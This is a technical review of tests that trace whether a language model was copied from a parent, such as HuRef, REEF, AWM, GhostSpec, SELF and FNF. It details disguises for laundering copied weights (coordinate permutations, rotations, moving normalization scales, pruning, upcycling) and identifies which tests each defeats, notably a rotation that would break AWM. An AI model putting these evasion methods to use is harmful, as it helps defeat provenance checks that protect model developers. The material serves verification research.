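Above all, the test has been tried on few truly independent models. The 52 MLP pairs come from two roots and the 45 GPT-2 pairs from three, so the margins are rough estimates. The best-tested real family is Llama 2, where the chat model and Vicuna scored 0.995 and 0.996 against seven independent models of the same shape. Thakur and Khoury state that all seven scored below $5\times10^{-5}$ in absolute value, but their own list gives OpenLLaMA-7B $4\times10^{-4}$. That is still nearly 2,500 times lower than the chat model's score, so the conclusion doesn't change. But with seven independent models the test cannot give a p-value below 1/8, however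 wide the gap. Two of the developers also supplied two versions each, so the seven may not be independent of one another.

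## Changing the coordinates of the whole network

Shuffling the hidden units of a feed-forward block does not change the residual stream, so coordinate 17, for example, still carries the same quantity in the copy as in the parent model. A launderer can also relabel the coordinates of the residual stream in every layer at once, and change the coordinates inside each attention head. The outputs stay the same, but hardly any number in the weight file keeps its original position.

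Changing the residual coordinates also changes the centered residual signature, which withstood every disguise that Thakur and Khoury tried. The signature comes from the branch product $M$, whose rows and columns correspond to residual coordinates. In the earlier example, swapping the two coordinates turns $M=\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\2&-3\end{pmatrix}$ into $\begin{pmatrix}-3&2\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$, and the cosine similarity between the old and new signatures is only 0.29. With 4,096 coordinates in random order, the similarity would be close to 0, as it is for an unrelated model.

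### Carrying one change through every layer

Zeng and colleagues worked out in the AWM paper which of these changes a standard transformer tolerates. Suppose a launderer replaces the residual vectors $X$ (one row per token) with $XT$ for some matrix $T$. The next component receives $X+f(X)$. For the coordinates to stay consistent, $f$ has to return $f(X)T$ when it is given $XT$, because then

$$XT+f(X)T=(X+f(X))T .$$

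When $f$ consists of several steps, $T$ passes through $f$ if it passes through each step in turn. A launderer who changed the coordinates in one layer but not the next would be adding vectors written in two different coordinate systems, and the model would produce nonsense.

The changes that pass through are combinations of three operations: a permutation $P$ of the coordinates, a diagonal matrix $D$ of plus and minus ones that flips the signs of some coordinates, and multiplication by a non-zero number $c$. The launderer multiplies the embedding matrix by $cPD$, so every residual vector $x$ becomes $cxPD$. The launderer then applies the same reordering and sign flips to the columns of the matrices that read from the residual stream (Q, K, V, gate, up and the final output matrix) and to the rows of the matrices that write to it (O and down), adding factors of $c$ where they are needed to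 cancel.

A model of width 4,096 has about $10^{14{,}250}$ possible combinations of coordinate order and signs. But the launderer uses the same one throughout the network, which gives the verifier a way to undo it.

### Why the normalization step blocks a rotation

RMSNorm comes before every component, so $T$ has to pass through it. Ignoring a constant factor, RMSNorm divides a vector by its length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale $\omega$. For example, in a residual stream of width 2 with scales $\omega=(2,1)$, a token's vector $(3,4)$ has length 5, so RMSNorm returns $(0.6\times2,\;0.8\times1)=(1.2,\,0.8)$.

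If the launderer swaps the coordinates, the vector becomes $(4,3)$. Swapping the scales as well, to $(1,2)$, gives $(0.8,\,1.2)$, which is the old result with its coordinates swapped. A sign flip is even easier because the scales don't have to change. The vector $(-3,4)$ gives $(-1.2,\,0.8)$.

Rotating by 45 degrees turns $(3,4)$ into $(-0.71,\,4.95)$. The length is still 5, and dividing by it gives $(-0.14,\,0.99)$. The next step needs the old result rotated by 45 degrees, which is $(0.28,\,1.41)$, so the scales would have to be $-2$ and $1.43$. But a second token with the vector $(4,3)$ would need scales of $5$ and $1.57$. No single pair of scales works for both tokens, so the rotation doesn't pass through. (A rotation by 90 degrees does, since it is only a swap and a sign flip.)

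Zeng and colleagues show that a rotation $U$ passes only if $U^\top\text{diag}(\omega)\,U$ is a diagonal matrix, because RMSNorm stores only one scale per coordinate. Trained models have different scales for different coordinates, so this condition generally fails unless $U$ is built from permutations and sign flips. Changes that stretch the space unevenly also fail, because they alter the lengths of different tokens' vectors by different factors.

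### Coordinates inside the attention heads

Each attention head has its own internal coordinates. In Llama-2-7B, a token's query and key in each head are vectors of 128 numbers, and the model uses only the dot products between queries and keys. If these vectors carried no position information, a launderer could multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose without changing the dot products.

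Rotary position embedding narrows the choice. It groups the numbers into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotations in a plane can be done in any order, so an extra fixed rotation of each pair, applied to both queries and keys, cancels in the dot product. If $R(i)$ is the rotation for position $i$ and $R$ is the extra one, then

$$R\,R(i)\,R(j)^\top R^\top=R(i)\,R(j)^\top .$$

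An arbitrary matrix would mix coordinate pairs that rotate at different speeds, so the changes to the queries and keys would no longer cancel. Multiplying a pair's queries by a number and dividing its keys by the same number still cancels.

The value and output matrices have no such protection. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, note that any invertible matrix $C$ can go between them in each head, with $W_V$ becoming $CW_V$ and $W_O$ becoming $W_OC^{-1}$. This is why the AWM paper concentrates on the embeddings, Q and K, where a launderer has the least freedom. For those matrices Zeng and colleagues arrive at

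$$W'_{\text{emb}}=c\,W_{\text{emb}}PD+E_{\text{emb}},\qquad W'_Q=c^{-1}U_QW_QPD+E_Q,$$

and the same form for K. $U_Q$ is the rotation inside the heads, which can differ from layer to layer. The $E$ terms collect whatever later training did to the weights.

All of this takes the launderer very little compute. Applying a random matrix inside every head of Llama-2-7B takes about $3\times10^{11}$ multiplications, a compute ratio of around $3\times10^{-12}$. The only loss of utility is again from rounding error.

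### A product that the disguise leaves alone

Two years before AWM, *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test with this sort of disguise in mind. Boyi Zeng is the first author of both papers. *HuRef* has two scores, PCS, which is the direct weight fingerprint, and ICS, which compares invariant terms. In most comparisons, "HuRef" refers to ICS.

To compute an invariant term, the verifier picks some sample tokens and takes their rows of the embedding matrix, $X$. The term for queries and keys is $XW_Q^\top W_KX^\top$, a table with one row and one column per token. In the disguised model the first half of the product becomes

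$$X'W_Q'^\top=(cXPD)(c^{-1}U W_QPD)^\top=XPD\,D^\top P^\top W_Q^\top U^\top=XW_Q^\top U^\top .$$

The scale cancels, and so do the permutation and the signs, because $PD$ times its own transpose is the identity. For the keys, the same steps give $XW_K^\top U^\top$. Multiplying the two halves gives

$$(XW_Q^\top U^\top)(XW_K^\top U^\top)^\top=XW_Q^\top U^\top U W_KX^\top=XW_Q^\top W_KX^\top ,$$

since $U^\top U$ is also the identity. What remains is the parent's own table. Each layer has two more terms like this one, for the value and output matrices and for the feed-forward block. Zhang and colleagues, who used ICS as a baseline for REEF, computed it from the last two layers only. HuRef then turns the terms into an image with an image generator, which is where its name, short for "human-readable fingerprint", comes from. Xu and colleagues add that the verification step uses zero-knowledge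 proofs, which let an owner prove a claim about the weights without revealing them.

The choice of sample tokens is a weak point that puts honest developers at risk but doesn't help launderers. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) argue in *SELF* that a malicious accuser could search for tokens that raise the ICS between two unrelated models and use the result as false evidence of theft.

### Singular values and eigenvalues

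SELF and GhostSpec, the test in *Ghost in the Transformer*, don't use sample tokens. Both use $W_Q^\top W_K$, the middle of HuRef's product, in which the changes inside the heads have already cancelled. Without $X$ on the outside, the permutation and signs remain, and the matrix becomes $(PD)^\top W_Q^\top W_K(PD)$. This reorders the rows and columns and flips some of their signs, neither of which changes the singular values.

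GhostSpec takes the singular values of this matrix and of the corresponding product of O and V, drops the small ones, and compares the two models layer by layer. Wang and colleagues tested it on 55 pairs built around Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, where its main version reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed descendants and false alarms) of 0.987. They chose each test's threshold to maximize its score on these same pairs, which inflates all the tests' scores. They then applied the fixed thresholds to 12 new pairs of about 3 and 32 billion parameters and classified them all correctly. In one close case, a secondary version of the test gave the unrelated MiniMA-3B a score of 0.6097 against Qwen2.5-3B, just below the cut-off of 0.61.

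To show why the products are necessary, they disguised a Llama-2 chat model and compared it with the original in two ways. Singular values taken directly from Q, K, V and O gave a similarity of 0.26, and those of the products gave 0.976. GhostSpec's formula gives 0.976 when the spectra are identical, so the second comparison showed no loss. However, the attack didn't change the whole network's coordinates. It shuffled the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks, which GhostSpec doesn't use, and rotated and rescaled the attention heads. The algebra of singular values implies that GhostSpec would also survive a relabelled residual stream, but this experiment didn't test that.

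SELF also uses the eigenvalues of $W_QW_K^\top$, the same two matrices multiplied in the opposite order. The residual coordinates are on the inside of this product, so the permutation and signs cancel. An invertible matrix $C$ inside the heads turns the product $N$ into $CNC^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. The fingerprint consists of the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues from each of the first eight layers, 4,096 numbers in total. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between two models' fingerprints, so a low score indicates that they are related. In the main comparison, known descendants of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B scored below 21 and unrelated models above 34, and Zhang, Xu and Zheng set the threshold at 24. Sheared-Llama-1.3B before its continued pretraining, a heavily pruned descendant of Llama-2-7B, scored 23.25, just under the threshold.

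They checked the disguises on OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Meta. They ran the original and the disguised copy on the same ten random tokens and recorded the largest change in any logit and the change in the fingerprint.

| Disguise | Largest change in a logit | Fingerprint distance |
|---|---|---|
| One random permutation of the residual stream | 0.000082 | 0.0049 |
| Random invertible matrices in the heads of one layer (layers 0 to 7, separately) | 0.00007 to 0.00066 | 0.0031 to 0.0194 |
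| The same in all eight layers at once | 0.00026 | 0.0259 |

These tests confirm that the copies still work, at least on ten tokens, a check that many tests of disguises omit. The worst distance is about 1/900 of the threshold. OPT isn't typical of current models, however. It adds learned position vectors to the embeddings instead of using rotary encoding, so its heads accept any invertible matrix, and most of these would break a model like Llama. The invariance carries over to Llama because a launderer has fewer options there.

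A test that keeps only singular values and eigenvalues discards most of the information in the matrices, such as which directions they stretch. Two unrelated matrices can have similar spectra, which is why raw singular values did poorly on Thakur and Khoury's small language models. GhostSpec and SELF seem to avoid this problem on large models, but the evidence is a few dozen pairs.

### Undoing the disguise with the embedding matrix

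AWM works out the disguise and reverses it. Each column of the embedding matrix holds the values of one residual coordinate for every token in the vocabulary. The launderer can reorder the columns and flip their signs, but can't reorder the rows, because each row has to keep representing the same token. The verifier can therefore identify each column by its values.

The first step computes the cosine similarity between every column of one embedding matrix and every column of the other, using only the tokens that both vocabularies contain. The Hungarian algorithm then matches the columns by absolute similarity, which recovers $P$. The signs of the matched similarities give $D$. The scale $c$ has no effect because cosine similarity does not depend on vector length.

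In the second step, the verifier applies $P$ and $D$ to the parent's Q and K matrices in every layer, so that they differ from the suspect model's only by rotations inside the heads. REEF applies CKA to activations, with one row per probe input, whereas AWM applies it to weights, with one row per residual coordinate. The rotations therefore only mix the columns, which doesn't change CKA. The final score is the average over all the Q and K matrices.

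AWM uses the corrected version of CKA because the uncorrected version has a bias that makes random noise look similar. For two 4,096 × 4,096 noise matrices, the formula $d/(d+n)$ gives the uncorrected version an expected score of 0.5. When Zeng and colleagues used that version in AWM, the average Z-score fell from 356 to 18 for fine-tuned descendants and from 218 to 11 for descendants with long continued pretraining. The column matching is more robust and still worked with only 100 shared tokens. The full comparison takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

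To test this, they applied a permutation, sign flips, a constant scale and an orthogonal change of coordinates to Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. All 20 copies scored 100%, but they had received no further training, so the result mainly confirms that the code matches the algebra. AWM also recognised every ordinary descendant in its testbed, but none of those had been disguised. A launderer would naturally do both, relabelling the residual stream and then training the model for a long time. That training would blur the embedding columns, leaving the matching with less information. The matching would probably still work after light fine-tuning, which barely changes the embeddings, but whether it would work after training on trillions of tokens is an open question.

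### The permutation test in the REEF paper

HuRef's inventors designed ICS to survive permutation, and the algebra above implies that it does. Yet Zhang and colleagues report in the REEF paper that when they compared Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B with permuted copies of themselves, ICS, PCS and a logits test all dropped to nearly 0, while REEF stayed at 1. Wang and colleagues ran three of the same tests on their own permuted copy of Llama-2-7B and got very different results.

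| Test | REEF paper, Llama-2-7B | REEF paper, Mistral-7B | REEF paper, Qwen-1.5-7B | GhostSpec paper, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.3863 |
| ICS | 0.1918 | 0.9847 | 0.9912 | not reported |
| Logits | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 |
| REEF | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

ICS fell on only one of the three models, so Zhang and colleagues' own figures contradict their sentence about it.

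If a disguise keeps the model working, a test that compares logits has to score close to 1, as it did for Wang and colleagues. The score of 0 in Zhang and colleagues' row for logits means that the logits being compared were different after the permutation. Zhang and colleagues write that they permuted the columns of both the weight matrices and the feature representations. Either they treated the recorded logits as representations and scrambled them too, or they permuted weights without making the matching changes elsewhere, in which case the model no longer worked. Their description of the experiment doesn't mention checking that the model still worked.

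So the experiment doesn't show that ICS fails against a working disguise. If the permutation had been consistent throughout the network, ICS would have been 1 on all three models, so even 0.98 and 0.99 are too low for a correct disguise.

REEF's perfect score in this test is also weak evidence, because CKA ignores the order of the columns in an activation matrix. REEF would score 1 whether or not the permuted model could still produce coherent text. The conclusion is still correct, because a consistent disguise changes the activations from $X$ to $cXPD$, and CKA cancels all three factors.

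The PCS figures fit this reading. Wang and colleagues shuffled only the feed-forward units and got a PCS of 0.39, which is in the range Tang and colleagues measured after the same kind of shuffle. A PCS of 0 requires moving the embeddings and everything else too. The REEF paper's scaling test multiplied everything by 0.8, and every test passed.

### What the proofs assume

Zeng and colleagues assume that the suspect model runs the standard computation, that its attention scores match the parent's, and that its outputs are similar or identical to the parent's. A launderer who publishes modified model code along with the weights could add steps that the formulas don't cover, though anyone can read the code. A launderer who accepts worse outputs can also change the model in more ways, but the proofs don't establish how much worse the outputs would be.

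A gap remains even for standard code and identical outputs. The AWM paper shows that a change of coordinates works if it passes through every step separately. It doesn't show that a change has to do so. In the two-dimensional example, the 45-degree rotation failed because it turned the scales $(2,1)$ into the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and RMSNorm can store only the two diagonal numbers. But the next operation is always a multiplication by a full matrix, such as Q or K, and a full matrix can absorb all four. If the learned scales move into the matrices that follow, RMSNorm only divides by the vector's length, which no rotation changes. Then any rotation of the residual stream preserves the outputs, with the standard code. The restriction to permutations and sign flips therefore holds for models whose scales stay in the normalization step, and a launderer doesn't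 have to leave them there.

AWM would probably fail against such a rotation. Every column of the rotated embedding matrix is a mixture of all the old columns, so there are no pairs to match. CKA cancels rotations inside the heads but not rotations of the rows. According to the AWM paper's analysis, the orthogonal change in its published test was inside the heads. The centered residual signature would fail too.

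The other tests would do better. REEF is immune because CKA ignores any rotation of the activations. The rotation cancels in the matrix products that HuRef, GhostSpec and SELF compute, so only the relocated scales disturb them. A verifier can correct for this by multiplying the scales into both models' matrices before comparing them. AWM could also be repaired. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, so its embeddings give a verifier far more equations than are needed to solve for the rotation. But a rotation has millions of adjustable numbers, and fitting them would also raise the scores of unrelated models. Zeng and colleagues chose CKA for the heads to avoid fitting that many. The repaired test would need a new null distribution to be reliable.

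## Changing the model's shape: pruning, added layers and conversion to a mixture of experts

The disguises described so far don't change the size of any weight matrix. A launderer can also delete or duplicate parts of the parent model, then train the result for a while to repair the damage. Most of the weights still come from the parent, but the two models' entries no longer correspond one to one, so some lineage tests cannot compare them.

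### Removing layers, heads and coordinates

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero without changing the model's shape, and weight tests still work well after it. Wang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with a copy that had 70% of its weights pruned, followed by some retraining. The pair scored 0.965 on GhostSpec, above its threshold of 0.85, and 0.78 even on PCS, the direct weight fingerprint. Structured pruning removes whole layers, attention heads, feed-forward units or residual-stream coordinates, which makes the model smaller.

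Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Sheared LLaMA*, cut Llama-2-7B down to 2.7 and 1.3 billion parameters. They gave every layer, head, feed-forward unit and residual coordinate a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of that component remains, and trained the masks together with the weights. To reach a chosen shape they added a penalty to the training objective. For the heads of one layer it is

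$$\lambda\Big(\sum z-H\Big)+\varphi\Big(\sum z-H\Big)^2,$$

where the $z$ are the masks, $H$ is the number of heads wanted, and training raises $\lambda$ and $\varphi$ for as long as the count is off. A residual coordinate has one mask for the whole network, because all the layers share it. After 0.4 billion tokens they kept the components with the highest masks and threw the rest away.

Pruning damages the model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. The 1.3-billion-parameter version had a perplexity of 10.3 after pruning, which fell to 7.3 after another 4.4 billion tokens of training. The released models were trained on 50 billion tokens after pruning.

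### Adding layers and copying experts

Making a model larger is just as easy, because a developer can insert a second copy of a block without changing any dimension. The repeated block disrupts the later layers, which need further training to adjust. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, extends Mistral-7B from 32 to 48 layers.

Upcycling turns an ordinary ("dense") model into a mixture of experts, in which a small router network chooses the experts for each token. In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) started every expert as an exact copy of the feed-forward block it replaced. The router's weights started out random, and everything else, including attention and embeddings, carried over unchanged. In Google's T5 language models, they replaced half of the feed-forward blocks, using 32 experts for each.

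If $F$ is the original block and the router gives the chosen experts weights $g_e$, the new layer at first computes

$$\sum_e g_e\,F(x)=F(x)\sum_e g_e .$$

When the router weights add up to one, this equals $F(x)$, and the larger model behaves exactly like its parent before any training. Komatsuzaki and colleagues tried normalizing the weights this way. It helped their image models and hurt their language models, so the language models began with a small loss of quality. The conversion can therefore change a model's shape at almost no compute, though it produces a much larger file, and identical experts are no better than a single one until training makes them differ. (Whether Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE began as a Qwen model is the subject of a public dispute.)

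### Comparisons that break

PCS is a cosine similarity, so it can only compare vectors of the same length. Wang and colleagues report a PCS of 0.0000 between Llama-2-7B and both Sheared-LLaMA models, the same as for the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B. Camelidae-8x7B, a mixture of experts made from Llama 2, scored 0.02. A verifier who took these scores as evidence of independence would wrongly clear all three descendants. Adding layers lowers PCS less. An 11-billion-parameter extension of Mistral-7B scored 0.90, presumably because the original matrices kept their names and sizes.

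Thakur and Khoury's centered residual signature can't run on a pruned model because it requires both models to have the same width and depth. Upcycling preserves width and depth, so the signature could in principle compare each expert with the parent's feed-forward block. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GhostSpec using feed-forward matrices separated fine-tuned models from unrelated ones, but they preferred attention matrices because upcycling replaces the feed-forward blocks. The attention version works on Camelidae, an upcycled model. Its GhostSpec score of 0.976 is the highest the formula allows, so its attention matrices must be almost identical to the parent's.

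HuRef, SELF and REEF can all run on models of different widths because the size of what they compare doesn't depend on width, but their results may not be useful.

### Pairing up what is left

AWM treats a narrower model as an incomplete reordering of its parent, so its matching step leaves some of the parent's embedding columns unmatched. For models of different depth, it computes the similarity between every layer of one and every layer of the other, then uses the Hungarian algorithm a second time to find the best pairing. Pruned heads are harder to handle because they leave Q and K with missing rows, which CKA doesn't cancel exactly, though Zeng and colleagues argue that enough similarity remains.

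GhostSpec requires the paired layers to stay in order. Suppose a launderer deletes the second layer of a four-layer parent. The distances between the layers' singular values, in thousandths, might look like this:

| | Parent layer 1 | Parent layer 2 | Parent layer 3 | Parent layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect layer 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Suspect layer 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Suspect layer 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0.1 |

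The algorithm looks for the path from top to bottom with the smallest total, always moving right and adding 2 thousandths for every parent layer it skips. The best path uses parent layers 1, 3 and 4. Its average distance of 0.13 gives a similarity of 0.97. Pairing the first three layers of each model instead gives an average of 3.4 and a similarity of 0.58, so the verifier would miss the copy.

Wang and colleagues tested the alignment on Llama-2-7B and seven models of other depths, of which five were descendants and only two were unrelated, both Qwen models. The average gap between the scores of related and unrelated models was 0.92. The gap on their secondary score was 0.66, against 0.32 when they compared only the first layers of each model. Setting the skipping penalty to zero left the main gap at 0.92, so the ordering seems to account for the gap.

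The two Sheared-LLaMA models scored 0.905 (2.7B) and 0.889 (1.3B), which is not far above the threshold of 0.85.

### AWM's results pair by pair

The table gives the Z-scores for the pruned and upcycled models in AWM's testbed.

| Descendant | Parent | HuRef | REEF | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pruned** | | | | |
| Minitron-4B, fewer layers | Llama-3-8B | 28.3 | 0.52 | 344 |
| Minitron-4B, narrower | Llama-3-8B | 22.2 | 0.53 | 343 |
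| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.92 | 106 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | 0.33 | 1.15 | 12.1 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, before retraining | Llama-2-7B | 22.9 | 1.75 | 329 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | Llama-2-7B | 15.9 | 1.77 | 313 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, chat-tuned | Llama-2-7B | 16.0 | 1.78 | 312 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, before retraining | Llama-2-7B | 10.1 | 1.80 | 318 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Llama-2-7B | 7.6 | 1.79 | 298 |
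| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, chat-tuned | Llama-2-7B | 7.6 | 1.79 | 298 |
| **Upcycled** | | | | |
| Mixtral-8x7B, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B | 8.0 | 1.47 | 239 |
| LLaMA-MoE-v2 | Llama-3-8B | 42.5 | 0.47 | 332 |
| LLaMA-MoE, 4 of 16 experts active | Llama-2-7B | 24.6 | 0.64 | 332 |
| LLaMA-MoE, 2 of 16 experts active | Llama-2-7B | 21.6 | 0.64 | 326 |
| LLaMA-MoE, 2 of 8 experts active | Llama-2-7B | 24.9 | 0.62 | 332 |
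| Qwen1.5-MoE | Qwen-1.8B | 4.0 | 0.57 | 173 |
| MiniCPM-MoE | MiniCPM-2B | 11.4 | 1.49 | 150 |

The other three upcycled models are instruction-tuned versions of the three LLaMA-MoE models built from Llama 2. Their AWM and HuRef scores match those of the untuned versions to two decimal places, so the ten upcycled pairs amount to about seven independent ones.

At a 1% false positive rate, AWM detected all 20 models. HuRef detected eight of the pruned models and nine of the upcycled ones. PCS detected one pruned model and no upcycled ones. REEF detected none, and its AUC on upcycled models was 0.508, about chance.

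Zeng and colleagues report both Z-scores and raw similarities for several Llama 2 descendants, so the Z-scores here can be converted to similarities. Each additional unit of Z corresponds to about 0.28 percentage points. Mixtral's Z-score of 239 therefore corresponds to a similarity of about 67%, and Llama-3.2-1B's 12.1 to about 3.8%. No unrelated pair had a similarity above 1.5%.

Mixtral's ancestry is uncertain. *OLMoE* (2024) lists it as only "reportedly" upcycled. If the reports are wrong, the pair's 67% similarity is a very large false positive, but it is much easier to explain if they are right.

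### What the weakest pairs have in common

AWM's six lowest scores among all 60 descendants are for Llama-3.2-1B (12), Llama-3.2-3B (106), Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (135), MiniCPM-MoE (150), Qwen1.5-MoE (173) and Qwen2.5-Math-7B (178). Two of these models were pruned and two were upcycled into mixtures of experts, but the two 7B Qwen models kept their parent's shape, so a change of shape is not common to all six.

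Heavy training afterwards is the more likely cause. In each case the company or team that made the parent also made the descendant, and had its own pretraining data to continue with. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5-Math on another 1 trillion. Zeng and colleagues report that both weak mixtures of experts were trained on the parent company's own corpus, and that both Llama 3.2 models were trained to imitate the outputs of Llama-3-8B. They give no token counts for these four, so the explanation is an inference. HuRef's results also fit it, with Z-scores of 1.0 or less for both Llama 3.2 models and for all three Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models that had long further training.

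Sheared-LLaMA is a useful control for model size, because its 1.3-billion-parameter version is about as small as Llama-3.2-1B yet scored 298. Pruning alone reduced its raw similarity to about 90%, and 50 billion tokens of retraining lowered it by another 6 points.

The detection of Llama-3.2-1B is less certain than its Z-score implies. Every unrelated pair in the testbed consists of two models of the same nominal size. When one model is much narrower, the matching step has more of the parent's columns to choose from for each of the smaller model's columns, which could also raise the score of an unrelated model. A verifier would need a null distribution from unrelated pairs of one small and one large model before trusting 3.8%.

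### Groups of neurons that switch on together

The fingerprint in *FNF* compares how groups of neurons behave over the course of a text, so it doesn't need to match layers or coordinates. The verifier runs ten passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through each model and records the output of one block at every token. Independent component analysis, which neuroscientists use to find brain regions that work together, separates these signals into 64 patterns. The neurons that contribute most to each pattern form a group, and the group's average activity at each token gives a series of numbers.

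These series have one entry per token, regardless of the model's width. The verifier calculates the Spearman correlation between each of the 64 series from one model and each of the 64 from the other, then averages each pair's correlation over the ten passages. Spearman correlation compares only the rank order of values. The score is the highest of the 4,096 averages, and *FNF* treats a score above 0.5 as strong.

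The test on added layers used SOLAR-10.7B and Mistral-11B, a community model that also extends Mistral-7B.

| Pair | FNF | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B | 0.574 | 0.323 |
| Mistral-7B and Mistral-11B | 0.582 | 0.992 |
| SOLAR-10.7B and Mistral-11B | 0.796 | 0.332 |

*FNF* reports that its own test identified the common origin and that CKA failed. CKA did fail on SOLAR, but its score for Mistral-11B was close to the maximum. That score is weak evidence of common origin, since CKA also gave 0.907 to ChatGLM2-6B and Llama-3-8B, which are unrelated.

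FNF's scores need the same scrutiny. Unrelated pairs scored between 0.17 and 0.38, well below SOLAR's score. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.575 against Qwen1.5-7B, from an earlier generation, and 0.537 against the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. As far as anyone knows, Alibaba trained these models separately, without reusing weights between them. A score of 0.57 may therefore reflect a shared developer and similar training data rather than copying. FNF also takes the highest of 4,096 correlations, which raises every score, and its null distribution consists of only a handful of pairs.

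FNF did better on pruning. After four methods had each removed half the parameters of a Llama 2 chat model and of Vicuna, all eight scores were above 0.5, the lowest at 0.5007. CKA fell to 0.277 and 0.001 on the two models pruned with Wanda-sp. Such low scores might help a launderer, but *FNF* notes that excessive pruning can impair a model's function, and it reports no capability scores for the pruned copies.

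### What the changes cost

Most developers of these models openly named the parent and wanted a cheaper or better model. Their figures show what laundering could cost but are not evidence that anyone laundered a model.

Xia and colleagues report an average over 11 benchmarks of reading, common sense and knowledge:

| Model | Training tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (the parent) | 2 trillion | 64.6 |
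| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | 50 billion | 56.7 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B-v2 | 1 trillion | 55.7 |
| INCITE-Base-3B | 800 billion | 54.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 300 billion | 52.5 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 50 billion | 51.0 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 3 trillion | 50.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 300 billion | 48.9 |

Both pruned models beat every model of the same size that had been trained from scratch. Training on 50 billion tokens takes about 5% of the compute used to train OpenLLaMA-3B-v2. Xia and colleagues' headline figure of 3% is the share of compute they had used when their model matched it. Training with masks is about five times slower, but it lasts for only 0.4 billion tokens, so the pruning stage adds little compute.

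The ratio depends on the comparison model. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it is about 0.02 against TinyLlama, which was trained on an unusually large amount of data for its size, and about 0.15 against Pythia-1.4B, which scored two points lower.

Pruning leaves a model much less capable than its parent. The average score fell by 8 points for the larger pruned model and by almost 14 for the smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects where guessing gets 25%, Llama-2-7B scored 46.6 and Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B scored 26.4. A launderer who prunes a 7-billion-parameter model to pass it off as original work gets a much weaker model, and its similarity to the parent under AWM is still about 88%.

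Upcycling takes more compute and tends to improve the model. Komatsuzaki and colleagues used 46% of the original pretraining compute to upcycle T5-Large and 55% for T5-Base, and the upcycled models beat their dense parents by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. A mixture of experts trained from scratch needed about 120% of the dense model's pretraining compute to catch up with its upcycled counterpart. The researchers also report that upcycled models given around half of the dense model's pretraining compute beat from-scratch ones given all of it, which would put the compute ratio at 0.5 or lower.

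The advantage shrinks for a developer with a large budget. *OLMoE* describes upcycling OLMo-1B, a small open model trained on 2 trillion tokens, into eight experts with two active, and training it on another 610 billion. Its developers decided against upcycling for their final model. The dense weights are probably in a range that suits a dense model, which may limit how far the experts can move, and the new model inherits settings that nobody can change afterwards, such as the parent's initialization.

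A launderer who upcycles a model into a mixture of experts keeps the attention matrices and embeddings that AWM and GhostSpec use, unless he also wipes and retrains them. The LLaMA-MoE models still score over 90% similarity to Llama-2-7B on AWM.

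## Long continued pretraining

AWM's lowest scores were for models that had received extensive further training after they left their parent, and two of those models had kept the parent's architecture. Further training might therefore disguise a model's descent even when its architecture is unchanged. Continued pretraining means training a language model further on its original task, predicting the next token, with a large amount of new text. Developers do this openly to make specialist models. Meta trained Llama 2 on code to make Code Llama, Alibaba did the same with Qwen2.5 to make Qwen2.5-Coder, and Llemma is a mathematics model descended from Llama 2.

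### Why weights drift and what stays in place

Each training step changes every weight slightly. Many of the changes cancel out, but a new kind of text pushes the weights in directions that the old text did not, and those changes add up. Most training recipes also include weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number just below 1 at each step. If that number were 0.99999, decay alone would leave 37% of a weight's original value after 100,000 steps and 5% after 300,000. But training also rebuilds whatever the model still needs, so the parent's values don't simply fade at that rate.

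Cosine similarity between the original and new weights gives a sense of how far the weights have moved. If the total change is at right angles to the original weights and equally long, the cosine is 0.71. If it is 1.6 times as long, the cosine is 0.53, roughly the value between Code Llama and Llama-2-7B.

However, training doesn't reorder the coordinates of the residual stream, and each row of the embedding matrix still represents the same token. For example, the two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen siblings mentioned earlier had 91.5% of their coordinates in matching positions after separate specialist training.

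The strongest directions in a matrix also seem to move less than the weak ones. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared the Q matrix in layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B with the same matrix in its instruction-tuned version. The singular values were nearly the same. The directions with the largest singular values still lined up, while the weaker directions had rotated, by larger angles the smaller their singular values. A test that gives the strong directions more influence, such as CKA, which AWM applies to Q and K, should therefore keep working through more training than one that counts every weight equally, such as PCS.

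### Counting the added tokens

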